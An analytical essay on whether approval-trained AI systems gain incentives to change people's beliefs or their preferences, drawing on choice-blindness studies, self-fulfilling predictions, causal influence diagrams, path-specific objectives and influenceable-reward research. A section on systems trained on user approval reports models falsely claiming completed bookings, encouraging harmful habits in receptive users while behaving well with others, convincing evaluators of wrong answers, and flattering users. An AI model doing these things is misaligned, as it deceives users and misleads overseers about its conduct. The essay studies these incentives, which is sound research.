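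This is a weak test of the earlier result, though. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 28 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. Dilution is also not clearly bad news, as Williams acknowledges. Someone who stops at a stand halfway through a run on a hot day may like the idea of weaker lemonade. Williams also found signs that men and women responded differently, but the group that learned the difference afterwards included only five men.

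His point about swallowing matters more for a theory of perception than for whether beliefs and preferences are separate, because on either explanation the belief altered the experience that produced the preference. When they stated their preferences, both informed groups held the same true belief about the same beer, but they had acquired it at different times, and on average they preferred different drinks.

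The standard model can represent this only if the description of the state, in Savage's sense, includes the person's belief. Suppose a drinker rates ordinary beer at 5, MIT brew at 6 if she doesn't know what is in it, and MIT brew at 3 if she does. Her basic preference for whatever tastes better can stay the same throughout. The taste, which is a consequence, changes with her belief. Because her belief is part of the state, informing her both tells her which state she is in and moves her from one state to another.

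The barman knows this and never lies. If he mentions the vinegar before she tastes the two beers, she will prefer the ordinary one, and if he mentions it afterwards, she will prefer MIT brew. A rule against false statements doesn't determine when he must mention it. A separate rule that people must hear about ingredients before they drink would settle the matter. There is a good case for that rule, since she may care about what she swallows for reasons other than taste, and the woman who worries about fish should certainly hear how a fish died before she eats it.

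### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The barman's customer formed a true belief about the beer, but people can also form false beliefs about their own preferences. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

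Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Participants detected more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they wanted, but still missed most of them. Detection was no higher when the two faces looked less alike.

Many participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their real choice, such as a smile, while looking at a solemn face. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

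The effect extends beyond faces. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the two options were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

These findings make asking people a less reliable way to tell a changed belief from a changed preference. The participants meant what they said about the faces, but they were wrong about choices they had made a few seconds earlier.

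A false belief about one's preference would be fairly harmless if the preference didn't change. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether it does. Students at Lund University used a tablet to mark, on a line from 0 to 100 per cent, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for every pupil in elementary school. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved across the midpoint. A student who had marked 80 per cent might now see her mark at 25.

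Half the participants only read the answer aloud and said whether it meant they agreed with the proposal. The other half also explained why they held that view. Participants could change any answer they thought was wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

Attitudes moved towards the false answers in both groups and were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among the people who had given reasons. The first experiment included 140 people, and a second with 232 produced the same pattern. By contrast, Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier study by Taya and colleagues in which false feedback about choices between faces affected preferences at first but not after a week. Strandberg also identifies the invented reasons as an important part of how the change happens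 in his dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*.

When a student first accepted the altered answer, she had a false belief about herself. A week later, "I am against free homework help" may have been true, because her attitude had changed to match the belief. An observer who compared the two only after the second rating would find her belief accurate.

A rule about honesty would still forbid this manipulation, because the tablet displayed answers that the students had not given. But much of the change came from the reasons the students produced, and people can be led to produce reasons without being lied to. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Janis and King asked people to argue for a given estimate of something uncertain, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. People who argued for the estimate moved towards it more than people who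 did not take part. An assistant could ask the woman to set out the best case for eating fish, and truthfully tell her that it was an exercise.

It also isn't clear that the students' deeper preferences changed. Support for a policy is a derived preference, and a student who explains that free homework help would waste money on children who don't need it may simply have come to believe this.

### Whether there was a preference to change

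It may also be that many participants in these experiments had no settled attitude in the first place. Strandberg and colleagues describe a long dispute about this. Some psychologists think people construct political attitudes when asked for them. Others point to evidence that these attitudes are very stable, including a study in which people's party loyalties hardly changed over almost four decades.

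If the constructive view is right, a student who had never thought about homework help put down a mark because the survey required one. When she saw a different mark, she had nothing to compare it with, so she accepted it and gave reasons for it. On this view, the altered answer led her to form her first preference rather than replacing an existing one, and the result a week later shows only that people remember or stand by what they have argued for.

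This would explain why the students accepted so many altered answers, but one result in the second experiment fits it less well. People who are more involved in politics should have more settled views and so should have caught more of the alterations, but Strandberg and colleagues found no such correlation. Analytical skill did correlate with catching them. This is limited evidence, because someone can follow politics closely without having a view on homework. Strandberg and colleagues take a position between the two sides, arguing that political attitudes are stable in ordinary life but flexible once people start to argue about them.

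The disagreement affects whether we can judge the outcome by an earlier preference. If the student really supported homework help at 80 per cent, the tablet has turned her against something she wanted. If she had no view, we have no earlier preference to judge by. We can still object that the experimenters deceived her about what she had said, but we cannot say that she ended up further from what she wanted. Nor can we say this of a student who had no opinion about gambling with lives until she read about 200 people being saved.

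### Two true predictions about the opera

An invented case can leave out the complications that all the experiments involve. A woman who has heard only a few recordings of opera rates it 2 out of 10. An evening at home is worth 5 to her, so she will buy a season ticket only if she expects to end up rating opera at 5 or more. If she goes, she will acquire the taste and finish the season at 8; otherwise she will stay at 2.

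Let e be the rating she expects to reach and L(e) the rating she actually reaches:

L(e) = 8 if e is 5 or more

L(e) = 2 if e is less than 5

If she believes a prediction e, it comes true when L(e) = e. An adviser who knows all this and whom she trusts completely could make any of the following predictions.

| Predicted rating | What she does | Rating at the end of the season | Is the prediction true? |
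|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Goes | 8 | Yes |
| 6 | Goes | 8 | No, too low |
| 4 | Stays at home | 2 | No, too high |
| 2 | Stays at home | 2 | Yes |

A rule against false statements excludes 6 and 4 but permits both 8 and 2. Whichever the adviser picks, he tells her the truth and also determines what she likes. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that they become true because she believes them. Rewarding him for accuracy would not help, since his error is zero either way. Her trust also protects his record, because the prediction of 8 would turn out false if she ignored it and stayed at home.

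Her later judgement can't settle the question either, because she will be grateful to the adviser whether she goes or stays at home. If she goes, she will rate opera at 8 and an evening at home at 5. If she stays at home, she will still rate the evening at home at 5, but opera at only 2.

He could say nothing, but then the result depends on her own guess. If she would have guessed 4, he knows that his silence will leave her at 2.

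Expectations do not always have this power. Suppose her expectations only partly affect how a beer tastes to her, so that if she expects to rate it e, she rates it L(e) = 3 + 0.4e. If the barman predicts 8, she will rate it 6.2, and if he predicts 2, she will rate it 3.8. Only a prediction of 5 comes true, so a barman who must predict accurately has to say 5. Two different predictions could each come true only if her rating rose between them by as much as her expectation. Lee and colleagues found that knowing about the vinegar put many people off, but their experiment doesn't show that expectations about beer have nearly that strong an effect.

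The effect is that strong in the opera case because her expectation determines whether she has the experience at all. Raising her expectation from 4.9 to 5 is enough to make her go to the opera instead of staying home, and months of listening then develop her taste for it. This should be fairly common where people avoid things they expect to dislike but would come to like with practice.

An honest adviser could tell her that she will reach 8 if she goes and stay at 2 if she doesn't, which is better than predicting a single number. This conditional forecast is true whatever she believes, and it leaves the decision to her. If what she wants for its own sake is to enjoy her evenings, her existing preferences now favour the opera, because 8 is more than 5. Her preference for buying the ticket is then an ordinary derived one, and the adviser has only informed her.

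That solution works when she already has a preference about what to become. If she instead thinks that caring about opera would make her a snob or lead her to neglect her friends, the promise of an 8 would not count in opera's favor. Or she might never have asked herself whether she wants new tastes. Her answer may then depend on whether the adviser says she would gain a lifelong pleasure or give up her quiet evenings, even though both could be true.

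It also works less well when the belief itself produces the liking. Imagine a wine that she will rate at 8 if she expects an 8 and at 2 if she expects a 2. Even after the adviser tells her this, she doesn't know what to expect, because either expectation would prove correct. She can't settle the question by looking at the facts, as she normally could, because the fact she needs depends on the belief she is trying to form. A small hint from the adviser, such as a smile as he pours, could therefore determine how much she likes the wine.

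An adviser who earned a commission on opera tickets would predict 8, and one whose employer sold televisions would predict 2. A rule against false statements allows both predictions, so anyone who wanted to control this influence would also have to limit which goals the adviser may pursue.

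## What happens to an AI system's two incentives

An adviser on commission has a reason to predict that someone will come to love opera. Training on approval gives an AI system similar reasons. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use a diagram of causes and effects to find such incentives, by identifying which variables a system could gain from observing and which it could gain from controlling. A designer can then see which variables need extra protection. One of the paper's examples is a system that learns from rewards and should not take control of the mechanism that issues them.

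The drawing is a causal influence diagram, with a point for the system's action, one for its objective and one for each relevant variable in between. An arrow from one point to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the assistant that plans a woman's meals, the action is whatever it says and serves. Arrows run from the action to the world (above all, what is on her plate), to her beliefs and to her preferences, and from each of these three to her approval, which is the objective.

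*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a definition of control incentives that Everitt and others published a year earlier. A system has a control incentive over a variable when the expected score of its best plan would change if that variable alone took the value that some other action would have given it.

Suppose the woman rates a lentil stew at 0.5, whatever she thinks about fish. If the assistant can change her mind freely, its best plan is to halve both her probability that fish feel pain and the weight she gives to their pain, and then serve fish. The dinner then scores 5 − 0.2 × 10 = +3. Restoring only her probability to 0.4 or only the weight to 20 would lower the score to +1, so the assistant has a control incentive over both her belief and her preference.

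Even without numbers, the diagram shows that a control incentive over a variable is possible whenever a chain of arrows leads from the action, through that variable, to the objective. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive. If the woman gave fish pain no weight, there would still be a path through her belief, but the assistant would gain nothing by changing that belief.

This diagram has no arrow between beliefs and preferences, so whoever draws it assumes that the assistant can change one without affecting the other.

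### Protecting one variable

Everitt and others suggested removing the system's incentive to change a person's preferences by learning a model of what the person wants, freezing it, and scoring the system by the frozen model. The assistant would then gain nothing by lowering the weight to 10, because the score would still use 20.

Farquhar and colleagues treat this as one case of a more general method. The designer picks a variable to protect, Z, and a default action, such as serving the stew and saying nothing. The system then gets credit for the effects of its action on everything except Z:

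Score(action) = approval, given the world that the action brings about and the value that Z would have had under the default action

This is called a path-specific objective because it ignores any gain that reaches the objective by a path through Z. In the simplest test, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there even after a push.

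If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Likewise, if a friend persuades the woman to lower the weight to 10, the weight would also be 10 under the default action, so the dinner scores +1 and the assistant can serve it. That seems right. But in the ice cream test, the agent also took the short path when one of its own random moves had knocked the person into the river. Similarly, an assistant that lowered the weight by accident could serve the dinner the next day.

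Whether the method helps with the fish dinner depends on which variables the designer protects. The table compares five scoring rules. In each row, the assistant does one thing to change the woman's mind and then serves fish. The evidence supports a probability of 0.4 except in the second row, where it supports 0.2. Serving stew always scores 0.5, so the assistant scores higher with fish wherever the table shows +1.

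| What the assistant does first | Her approval | Weight held at 20 | Probability held at 0.4 | Both held | Weight held at 20, probability set by the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers her probability to 0.2 with a false claim | +1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lowers her probability to 0.2 with good evidence | +1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | +1 |
| Lowers the weight to 10 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −3 | −3 |

Holding the weight at 20 removes the incentive to change her preference but leaves the incentive to deceive her. Holding both quantities fixed removes both incentives, but it also removes any reward for telling her something true and useful. Only the last rule rewards the honest assistant and not the other two assistants. It keeps her preference where it was and sets her belief to what the evidence supports, so it needs a variable for each and someone to judge the evidence.

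Even a well-chosen path-specific objective removes only the system's incentive to change the protected variable, and the system may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions.

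In their simulation of a news recommender, users' interests were not stable. The system chose among ten types of article for ten types of user, who grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method also requires estimating how the protected variable would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the effects the score depends on. The designer has to simulate them or make further assumptions.

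### One variable instead of two

Suppose the designer cannot tell the woman's beliefs from her preferences and draws a single point for her cognitive state, meaning everything inside her that affects how she evaluates an outcome. The designer can then protect only all of it or none of it. The assistant gets +1 in every row of the table without protection and −3 in every row with it, including the row where it gave her good evidence.

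The assistant can still inform her, because a path-specific objective doesn't penalise changes to the protected variable. But if she asks whether fish feel pain, the assistant isn't rewarded for answering well, and nothing in its training would make the answer true or clear. Farquhar and colleagues give both preferences and political beliefs as examples of variables to protect, so a designer who follows them has to consider this drawback for beliefs too.

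*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person with a single cognitive state, θ. In the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed rule determines the reward. In the paper's model, the reward depends on θ, which the system's actions can change. The same event can therefore be worth different amounts to the same person at different times, and the designer has to decide which of that person's evaluations count.

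In one of their examples, an AI system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, its choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields only 30. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he hated the idea at first.

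Scoring by Bob's initial ratings prevents this if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same scoring leads the system to keep him one, even if he later begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Scoring a system by a person's initial evaluations can also reward actions that change those evaluations. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An assistant scored by that ambition should encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but the assistant still scores well by keeping him at it. On Everitt's definition, the assistant has no control incentive over the man's evaluations, because the score ignores any change in them. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for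 influence if every best plan changes how the person's cognitive state develops compared with doing nothing, whether or not that change earns the score.

They compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
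| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks in her first views, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts | The ones she would have had without the system | No credit for helping her improve on them, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter the course of her cognitive state | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
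| Privileged | Those of one cognitive state that the designer selects | The designer has to know which one is right |
| Unambiguously desirable | Those of every cognitive state she could reach, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They assume the designer knows how the person would evaluate everything in every cognitive state, so ignorance of her views can't explain the failures. But their evidence is a set of small invented cases, which show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. Two of the objectives fail mainly by doing too little, which is much less alarming than turning people into conspiracy theorists.

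They also argue that no rule based only on the numbers could always be right. They imagine Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want to do until she has started. Her ratings before and after match Bob's exactly, so any rule that stops the system from converting Bob also stops it from nudging Diana. Yet many people would object to converting Bob and approve of nudging Diana.

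A separate variable for beliefs might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The conspiracy theories that Bob comes to accept are presumably false, so a rule that scored outcomes by how well-founded people's beliefs are could penalize converting him without penalizing Diana's new energy. The rule would not help if Bob came to enjoy conspiracy theories without believing them, or if the unhappy poet changed in how much he cared about poetry. Separating beliefs from preferences would therefore solve only some of the problems that Carroll and colleagues found.

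The paper does not claim that changes in beliefs and changes in preferences are inseparable, but its model leaves the question open. An appendix says that it seems strange to count a change in a person's beliefs about the world as a change in her reward function, and that it is important to model beliefs separately. In the model, a change counts as a change in reward unless the best available method of learning from people can separate it from their preferences. Current methods can separate very little. For example, they might infer from a weak chess player's moves that she is trying to lose.

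Carroll and colleagues add that separating beliefs from preferences would still require a value judgement. Someone would have to decide that the system may not raise its score by making a person's beliefs worse. One way to implement this is to score every outcome as the person would evaluate it if her beliefs were correct, which is nearly how outcomes are scored in the last column of the fish dinner table.

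### Systems trained on what users liked

The most direct follow-up was a 2024 experiment in which Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim it had made bookings when it hadn't, and a therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed it. Even when only a small minority of users rewarded this behaviour, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Further safety training helped in some cases, but in others it only made the manipulation subtler.

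The false booking claims are a clear case of gaining approval by changing a belief, since the user approves only because she thinks she has a table. The therapy chatbot is harder to classify. It may have made its users care less about their health or misled them about the risks. Or it may have found people who already wanted encouragement and given it to them, in which case it didn't need to change their beliefs or preferences. Simulated users can't settle this, because they have no beliefs or preferences beyond what the simulation gives them.

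The clearest evidence for the first incentive comes from work with real people. Jiaxin Wen and others found in 2024 that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right, without making it better at the tasks. The questions had correct answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' beliefs against them.

It is harder to tell whether flattery changes beliefs or preferences. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In later experiments by other researchers, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly. They may have formed a false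 belief about who was to blame, come to care less about the other person, or both. The developer would see the same high ratings in each case.

None of these studies isolates a tendency in AI systems to change what people want for its own sake. This is only weak evidence that no such tendency exists, because most of the conversations were short and the researchers did not measure basic preferences. The studies do show that training on approval can reward influence that nobody intended, whether we call what it changes a belief or a preference.

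### Wanting someone to understand

Some remedies would let a system inform people as long as it has no stake in what they end up wanting. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers this idea for a hypothetical future AI with somewhat humanlike motivations and finds a lot to like in it. The idea fits the common intuition that people who change their minds after hearing some facts have decided for themselves, as long as nobody selected the facts to produce that particular change.

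He rejects it because he thinks such an AI would be most needed for discovering important and surprising things and explaining them to people. Someone who explains a difficult idea well cares whether the listener understands it, notices where she is confused, and looks for a clearer way to put it. Byrnes wants the AI to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who does this persistently. But the AI is then choosing what to say in order to produce a certain state in her mind, which is nominally a belief. Byrnes says that "beliefs and desires are entangled", so the AI is also optimising something related to what she will eventually want.

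The first part of the argument is convincing. A system that didn't care at all what people believed would have little reason to explain anything well. The meal assistant has the same problem when a designer protects the woman's whole cognitive state. The last step is less convincing. A biology teacher may foresee that some of his students will give up eating fish after a lesson on the nerves of fish, but that need not be his reason for teaching it. An AI could likewise be scored on whether people understand the lesson, and not on what they eat afterwards. That score would again be a path-specific objective, which works only if understanding the lesson and wanting something different are separate variables.

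Max Harms defends the separation in the comments. Harms had proposed, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for changing people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes had objected that even plainly true information can change what a person wants. Harms replies that the penalty should apply only to "terminal" values (basic preferences), not to plans. He accepts that an AI may change his plan to go to a store by telling him it is closed, but says it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering.

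Byrnes then edited the post to say he might have overstated the objection as it applies to people. He still thinks the proposal doesn't help him, because the distinction is too abstract for the kinds of goals he has any idea how to build into such an AI.

Harms's store example is easy, but his pig example is harder than he suggests. A listener who thought pigs feel only mild discomfort might learn from a vivid story that their pain is intense. That would change his belief about something he already cared about. If he already knew this and the story only made it harder to put out of mind, the effect would be closer to a change in preference. The AI could tell him the same true story in both cases, so a penalty on changing basic preferences would require it to predict which effect the story would have on him.

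Another commenter suggests that the AI should try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, without aiming for any particular conclusion. If people still rejected a good argument out of prejudice, the AI would not try to circumvent the prejudice. This seems the most promising reply, since it rewards clear explanation without rewarding agreement. It works well for an argument about the nerves of fish, because an examiner could test whether someone understands the argument without asking whether she accepts it. Understanding and acceptance are harder to separate for a moral argument, since some philosophers would say that a person who follows every step of an argument against cruelty and remains unmoved has not fully understood it.

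Another comment points out that a well-meaning believer in a conspiracy theory also wants other people to understand, and cannot tell by introspection that he differs from the disagreeable nerd. So a reward for changing beliefs is only as good as the standard used to judge what is true. The same applies to the scoring rule that worked best for the fish dinner, in which the probability follows the evidence.

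Byrnes also considers letting an AI learn from people which kinds of influence they consider good. He worries that an AI with some other strong goal could then gradually change people's standards while regarding its influence as helpful advice. The AI would have a control incentive over the standard meant to restrain it. He isn't sure how serious the problem is. His argument concerns future systems with human-like motivations, and he declines to apply it to language models.

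### Four changes to the diagram

The two incentives are separate if the original diagram is correct, with one point for beliefs, one for preferences and no arrow between them. Each of the four mechanisms that make beliefs and preferences hard to separate changes this diagram in a different way. Overall, the incentive to change factual beliefs remains separate more often than the incentive to change preferences does.

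Suppose an assistant persuades the woman that an animal's pain doesn't matter morally. Her probability that fish feel pain stays at 0.4, so the incentive to mislead her about fish is unaffected, and a designer can still deal with it separately. It is harder to decide where to put her moral view, because that depends on what moral judgements are, which is disputed. If the view belongs with her beliefs, the score should follow the best moral arguments, but if it belongs with her preferences, the score should use the view she held before. A designer could avoid taking sides by giving moral views their own point in the diagram and protecting it, but the assistant would then gain nothing from giving her a good moral argument. The diagram would also still need another point for her appetite, since people do not always want what they judge to be good.

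Concept revision adds a third incentive to the original two. Suppose the score holds the weight on cruelty at 20 and uses accurate probabilities for how the fish died. The assistant can still raise the score of a dinner of suffocated fish by getting the woman to stop counting suffocation as cruel. The designer could also hold her old criteria for cruelty fixed, but if they support two answers about whether suffocation is cruel, someone has to choose one before the dinner can be scored.

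Scoring by earlier preferences works worst after an ontological shift, because the woman's old utility function may no longer give the dinner a number, leaving nothing to hold fixed. When the man stops believing in his ancestors' ghosts, his old function still gives an answer, but he may have good reason to distrust it. An assistant that told him the truth about ghosts could then gain approval by steering him towards whichever new values were easiest to satisfy. If Vanessa Kosoy is right that every picture of the world a person can adopt comes with a translation into a fixed set of older terms, the two incentives remain separate even here. Otherwise, the assistant has a single incentive to influence his picture of the world and his values together.

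Self-fulfilling expectations add an arrow from beliefs to preferences. Protecting the opera-goer's tastes from direct influence is then not enough, because the adviser's prediction can still change her expectation, which changes her taste and then her approval. A rule about honesty does not block this path. A path-specific objective can exclude the resulting gain in approval by scoring the season according to the taste she would have had anyway, but the adviser would then never get credit for introducing her to something she would be glad to have discovered. The two incentives remain distinct, but a designer can't remove the second without also discouraging some help that she might want.

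The wording of a question can affect a person's choice without changing her beliefs. If the wording gives her no information about the world or the speaker, a system that selects it to win approval is influencing only her preference. This is the clearest case of a separate incentive to influence preferences, and a rule requiring honesty would not cover it. But protecting her preference means keeping it as it was before she heard the question, and she may not have had one then.

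## Judging an influence by how it works instead of what it changes

Applying a rule that protects the woman's preferences but not her beliefs requires determining which of the two an influence has changed. This may be impossible when she stops counting suffocation as cruel. Some researchers have therefore proposed judging an influence by something that may be easier to determine, such as how much it changes a person or whether the person would approve of how it works.

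### How far a person has moved

The simplest proposal compares a person with how she would have been if the system had done nothing. Max Harms, who suggested penalising changes to people's values as a stopgap, wrote the idea as a formula in 2024:

Score(plan) = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is roughly how much the plan increases the effect of the person's choices on what happens. Similarity measures how closely the probabilities of her having various values under the plan match the probabilities if the system does nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.

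Suppose that without the assistant, the woman has a 90 per cent chance of still giving fish pain a weight of 20 next year and a 10 per cent chance of giving it 10. With the assistant, each has a 50 per cent chance. Harms leaves open how to calculate similarity, but if we use the overlap, it is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A plan that would otherwise score 10 then scores 6. This still beats a plan that leaves her values alone and scores 5 for empowerment, so the formula discourages changing her values without forbidding it. (Harms has since abandoned the formula because of a separate error. Its measure of empowerment could reward a system for ruining the world.)

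Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, set limits instead of a price. They measure how far a person's preferences have diverged from what they would have been under a reference policy:

Δ(t) = d(expected preferences at time t with the system, expected preferences at time t under the reference policy)

Here d is some measure of distance. Δ(t) may never exceed a cap, and its sum over time may never exceed a budget. The designer chooses the reference policy, which could be minimal intervention or, for a system that teaches, what a human tutor would have done.

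If the person's preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what she would choose in a fixed situation. This makes the method attractive for concept revision. Suppose the woman would accept a dinner of suffocated fish with probability 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.7 after a month with the assistant. Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures they mention, ranges from 0 to 1 in bits and is about 0.3 here. If the cap is 0.1, the assistant has broken the rule, whether it changed her concept of cruelty, her feelings about fish or her beliefs.

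But this works only if a "fixed situation" means the same fish on the same plate. Elsewhere in the paper, a decision context includes both the state of the world and the person's beliefs. If her beliefs also have to stay fixed, the observer needs to know what they are, and so must again separate them from her preferences. The model already has separate variables for the two, and a rule that factual errors affecting her preferences should not be expected to grow. That rule doesn't cover moral disagreement, so only the limit on preferences could apply to an assistant that argued that fish pain doesn't matter.

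The limits also have odd effects. Kanwal and Tran want to restrict how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures the distance from the reference policy rather than the change since the previous step, so an assistant could shift preferences by the full amount the cap allows in a day. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 days uses 10 units, while a shift of 0.5 that wears off after 10 days uses 5, so a lesson that the woman remembers can use more of the budget than a larger manipulation that she gets over. Because the formula compares expected preferences, it also misses changes that cancel out. If the assistant is equally likely to raise her weight from 20 to 30 or lower it to 10, the average is still 20 and the divergence is zero. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch, and a designer could fix these faults by comparing whole distributions,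 as Harms does, and by counting each change once.

True information is a harder problem because it can also change what people care about. Harms acknowledges that his rule would discourage a system from talking about the history of philosophy. It could also give a system a reason to undo the effects of its own honesty. If accurate facts about pigs made someone care less about them, the system could return him to the baseline by telling him harrowing stories until he cared as much as before. The system would also have no reason to protect him from a propagandist who would have changed his values in its absence, because the baseline includes whatever other people would have done to him.

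Harms has an answer to each problem. He told Byrnes that the penalty should apply only to basic preferences, so that a system could still inform people. This keeps the baseline usable, but only by bringing back the distinction between beliefs and preferences.

To deal with the propagandist, he would compare what the person values now with what she would value if the system froze for a moment, rather than with what she would have valued if it had never acted. The system could then help her keep the propagandist out, because freezing for a minute would hardly affect her values. But a slow manipulation would also pass this test, since one minute of it hardly affects her values either.

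The other way to allow for information is to choose a better baseline. If the reference policy is a good biology teacher, the assistant can tell the woman whatever such a teacher would have told her without using any of its budget. But the result can then depend on which teacher is chosen. Suppose she ends the year with a weight of 20, the same as if she had been left alone. A teacher who campaigned against fishing would have raised it to 30, and one who fished would have lowered it to 10. The assistant has therefore moved her by 0 measured against leaving her alone, but by 10 measured against either teacher.

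Kanwal and Tran accept that doing nothing is the wrong baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, as with addiction or discrimination. A system that helps a compulsive gambler lose interest in betting may depart from that baseline as much as one that gets someone else hooked. A designer who uses a baseline may not have to classify the change as one of belief or preference, but still has to decide which course of development the person should be compared with.

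### Whether the person reasoned her way there

Philosophers who write about manipulation mostly look at how an influence works rather than how far it moves someone. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals for those states. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence and fear should fit the danger. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Both accounts cover changes in what a person thinks and what she wants.

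Nora Ammann applied a similar idea to AI in a 2023 series of essays on value change. She thinks the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on the process, not on the values that result. Roughly, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person could direct it and the process didn't undermine their ability to do so.

These accounts suggest asking whether the change came through the person's own reasoning, and whether it could survive her knowing what the influencer was doing. The assistant, for example, sends the woman true reports of terrible treatment of animals until suffocation no longer seems cruel to her. The reports aren't about suffocation, so unless she uses "cruel" as a relative term, they give her no reason to stop calling it cruel. The change did not come through her reasoning, and we can say this without deciding whether it was a change of belief or preference.

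If the assistant told her why it had picked those reports, she might stop reading them, but if she read on, her concept might narrow anyway. Levari and colleagues found that students' concept of blue widened even when they knew that blue dots would become rare. So an effect can survive disclosure because the person can't resist it. It is better to ask whether she would still agree to the influence once she understood it.

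Consent doesn't prove that an influence isn't manipulative either. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that people consent to influence from therapists and coaches, which turns what might have been manipulation into guidance. Another replies that a fair number of these people later feel manipulated. People who consent are predicting, from what they know of the therapist's or coach's character and skill, that they will welcome the changes, and they can be wrong.

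Byrnes has a more fundamental doubt about the idea of a person's own reasoning. He thinks people ordinarily judge manipulation by tracing an action back to whoever's free will started it. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the action seems to originate with Bob. But this assumes that free will has no causes, when even a person's deepest desires depend on her biology and surroundings. Byrnes concludes that the better a system can model a person, the less sense it makes to say that the system is or isn't manipulating her.

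A commenter replies by describing deception without mentioning free will. One party says something false or incomplete that predictably gives another party false beliefs, and the second party acts on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This seems right, and we can describe reasoning in causal terms too. A woman who gives up fish after reading about their nerves has reasoned her way to that decision if different evidence would have led her to a different one. Even if a system could predict her perfectly, she would still differ in this way from someone who gave up fish under hypnosis. The reply works less well for desires that don't depend on evidence, since it is unclear what they should respond to.

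Another objection is that opposite outcomes can pass the same test. Suppose one philosophy tutor believes that an animal's pain matters morally and another believes that it doesn't. Each spends a month presenting the woman with the best arguments for his view, answers her questions honestly, explains what he is doing and leaves her free to stop. She thinks hard throughout. She might end up refusing fish with the first tutor and eating it with the second. The test permits both outcomes, just as a rule against false statements permitted both predictions about the opera.

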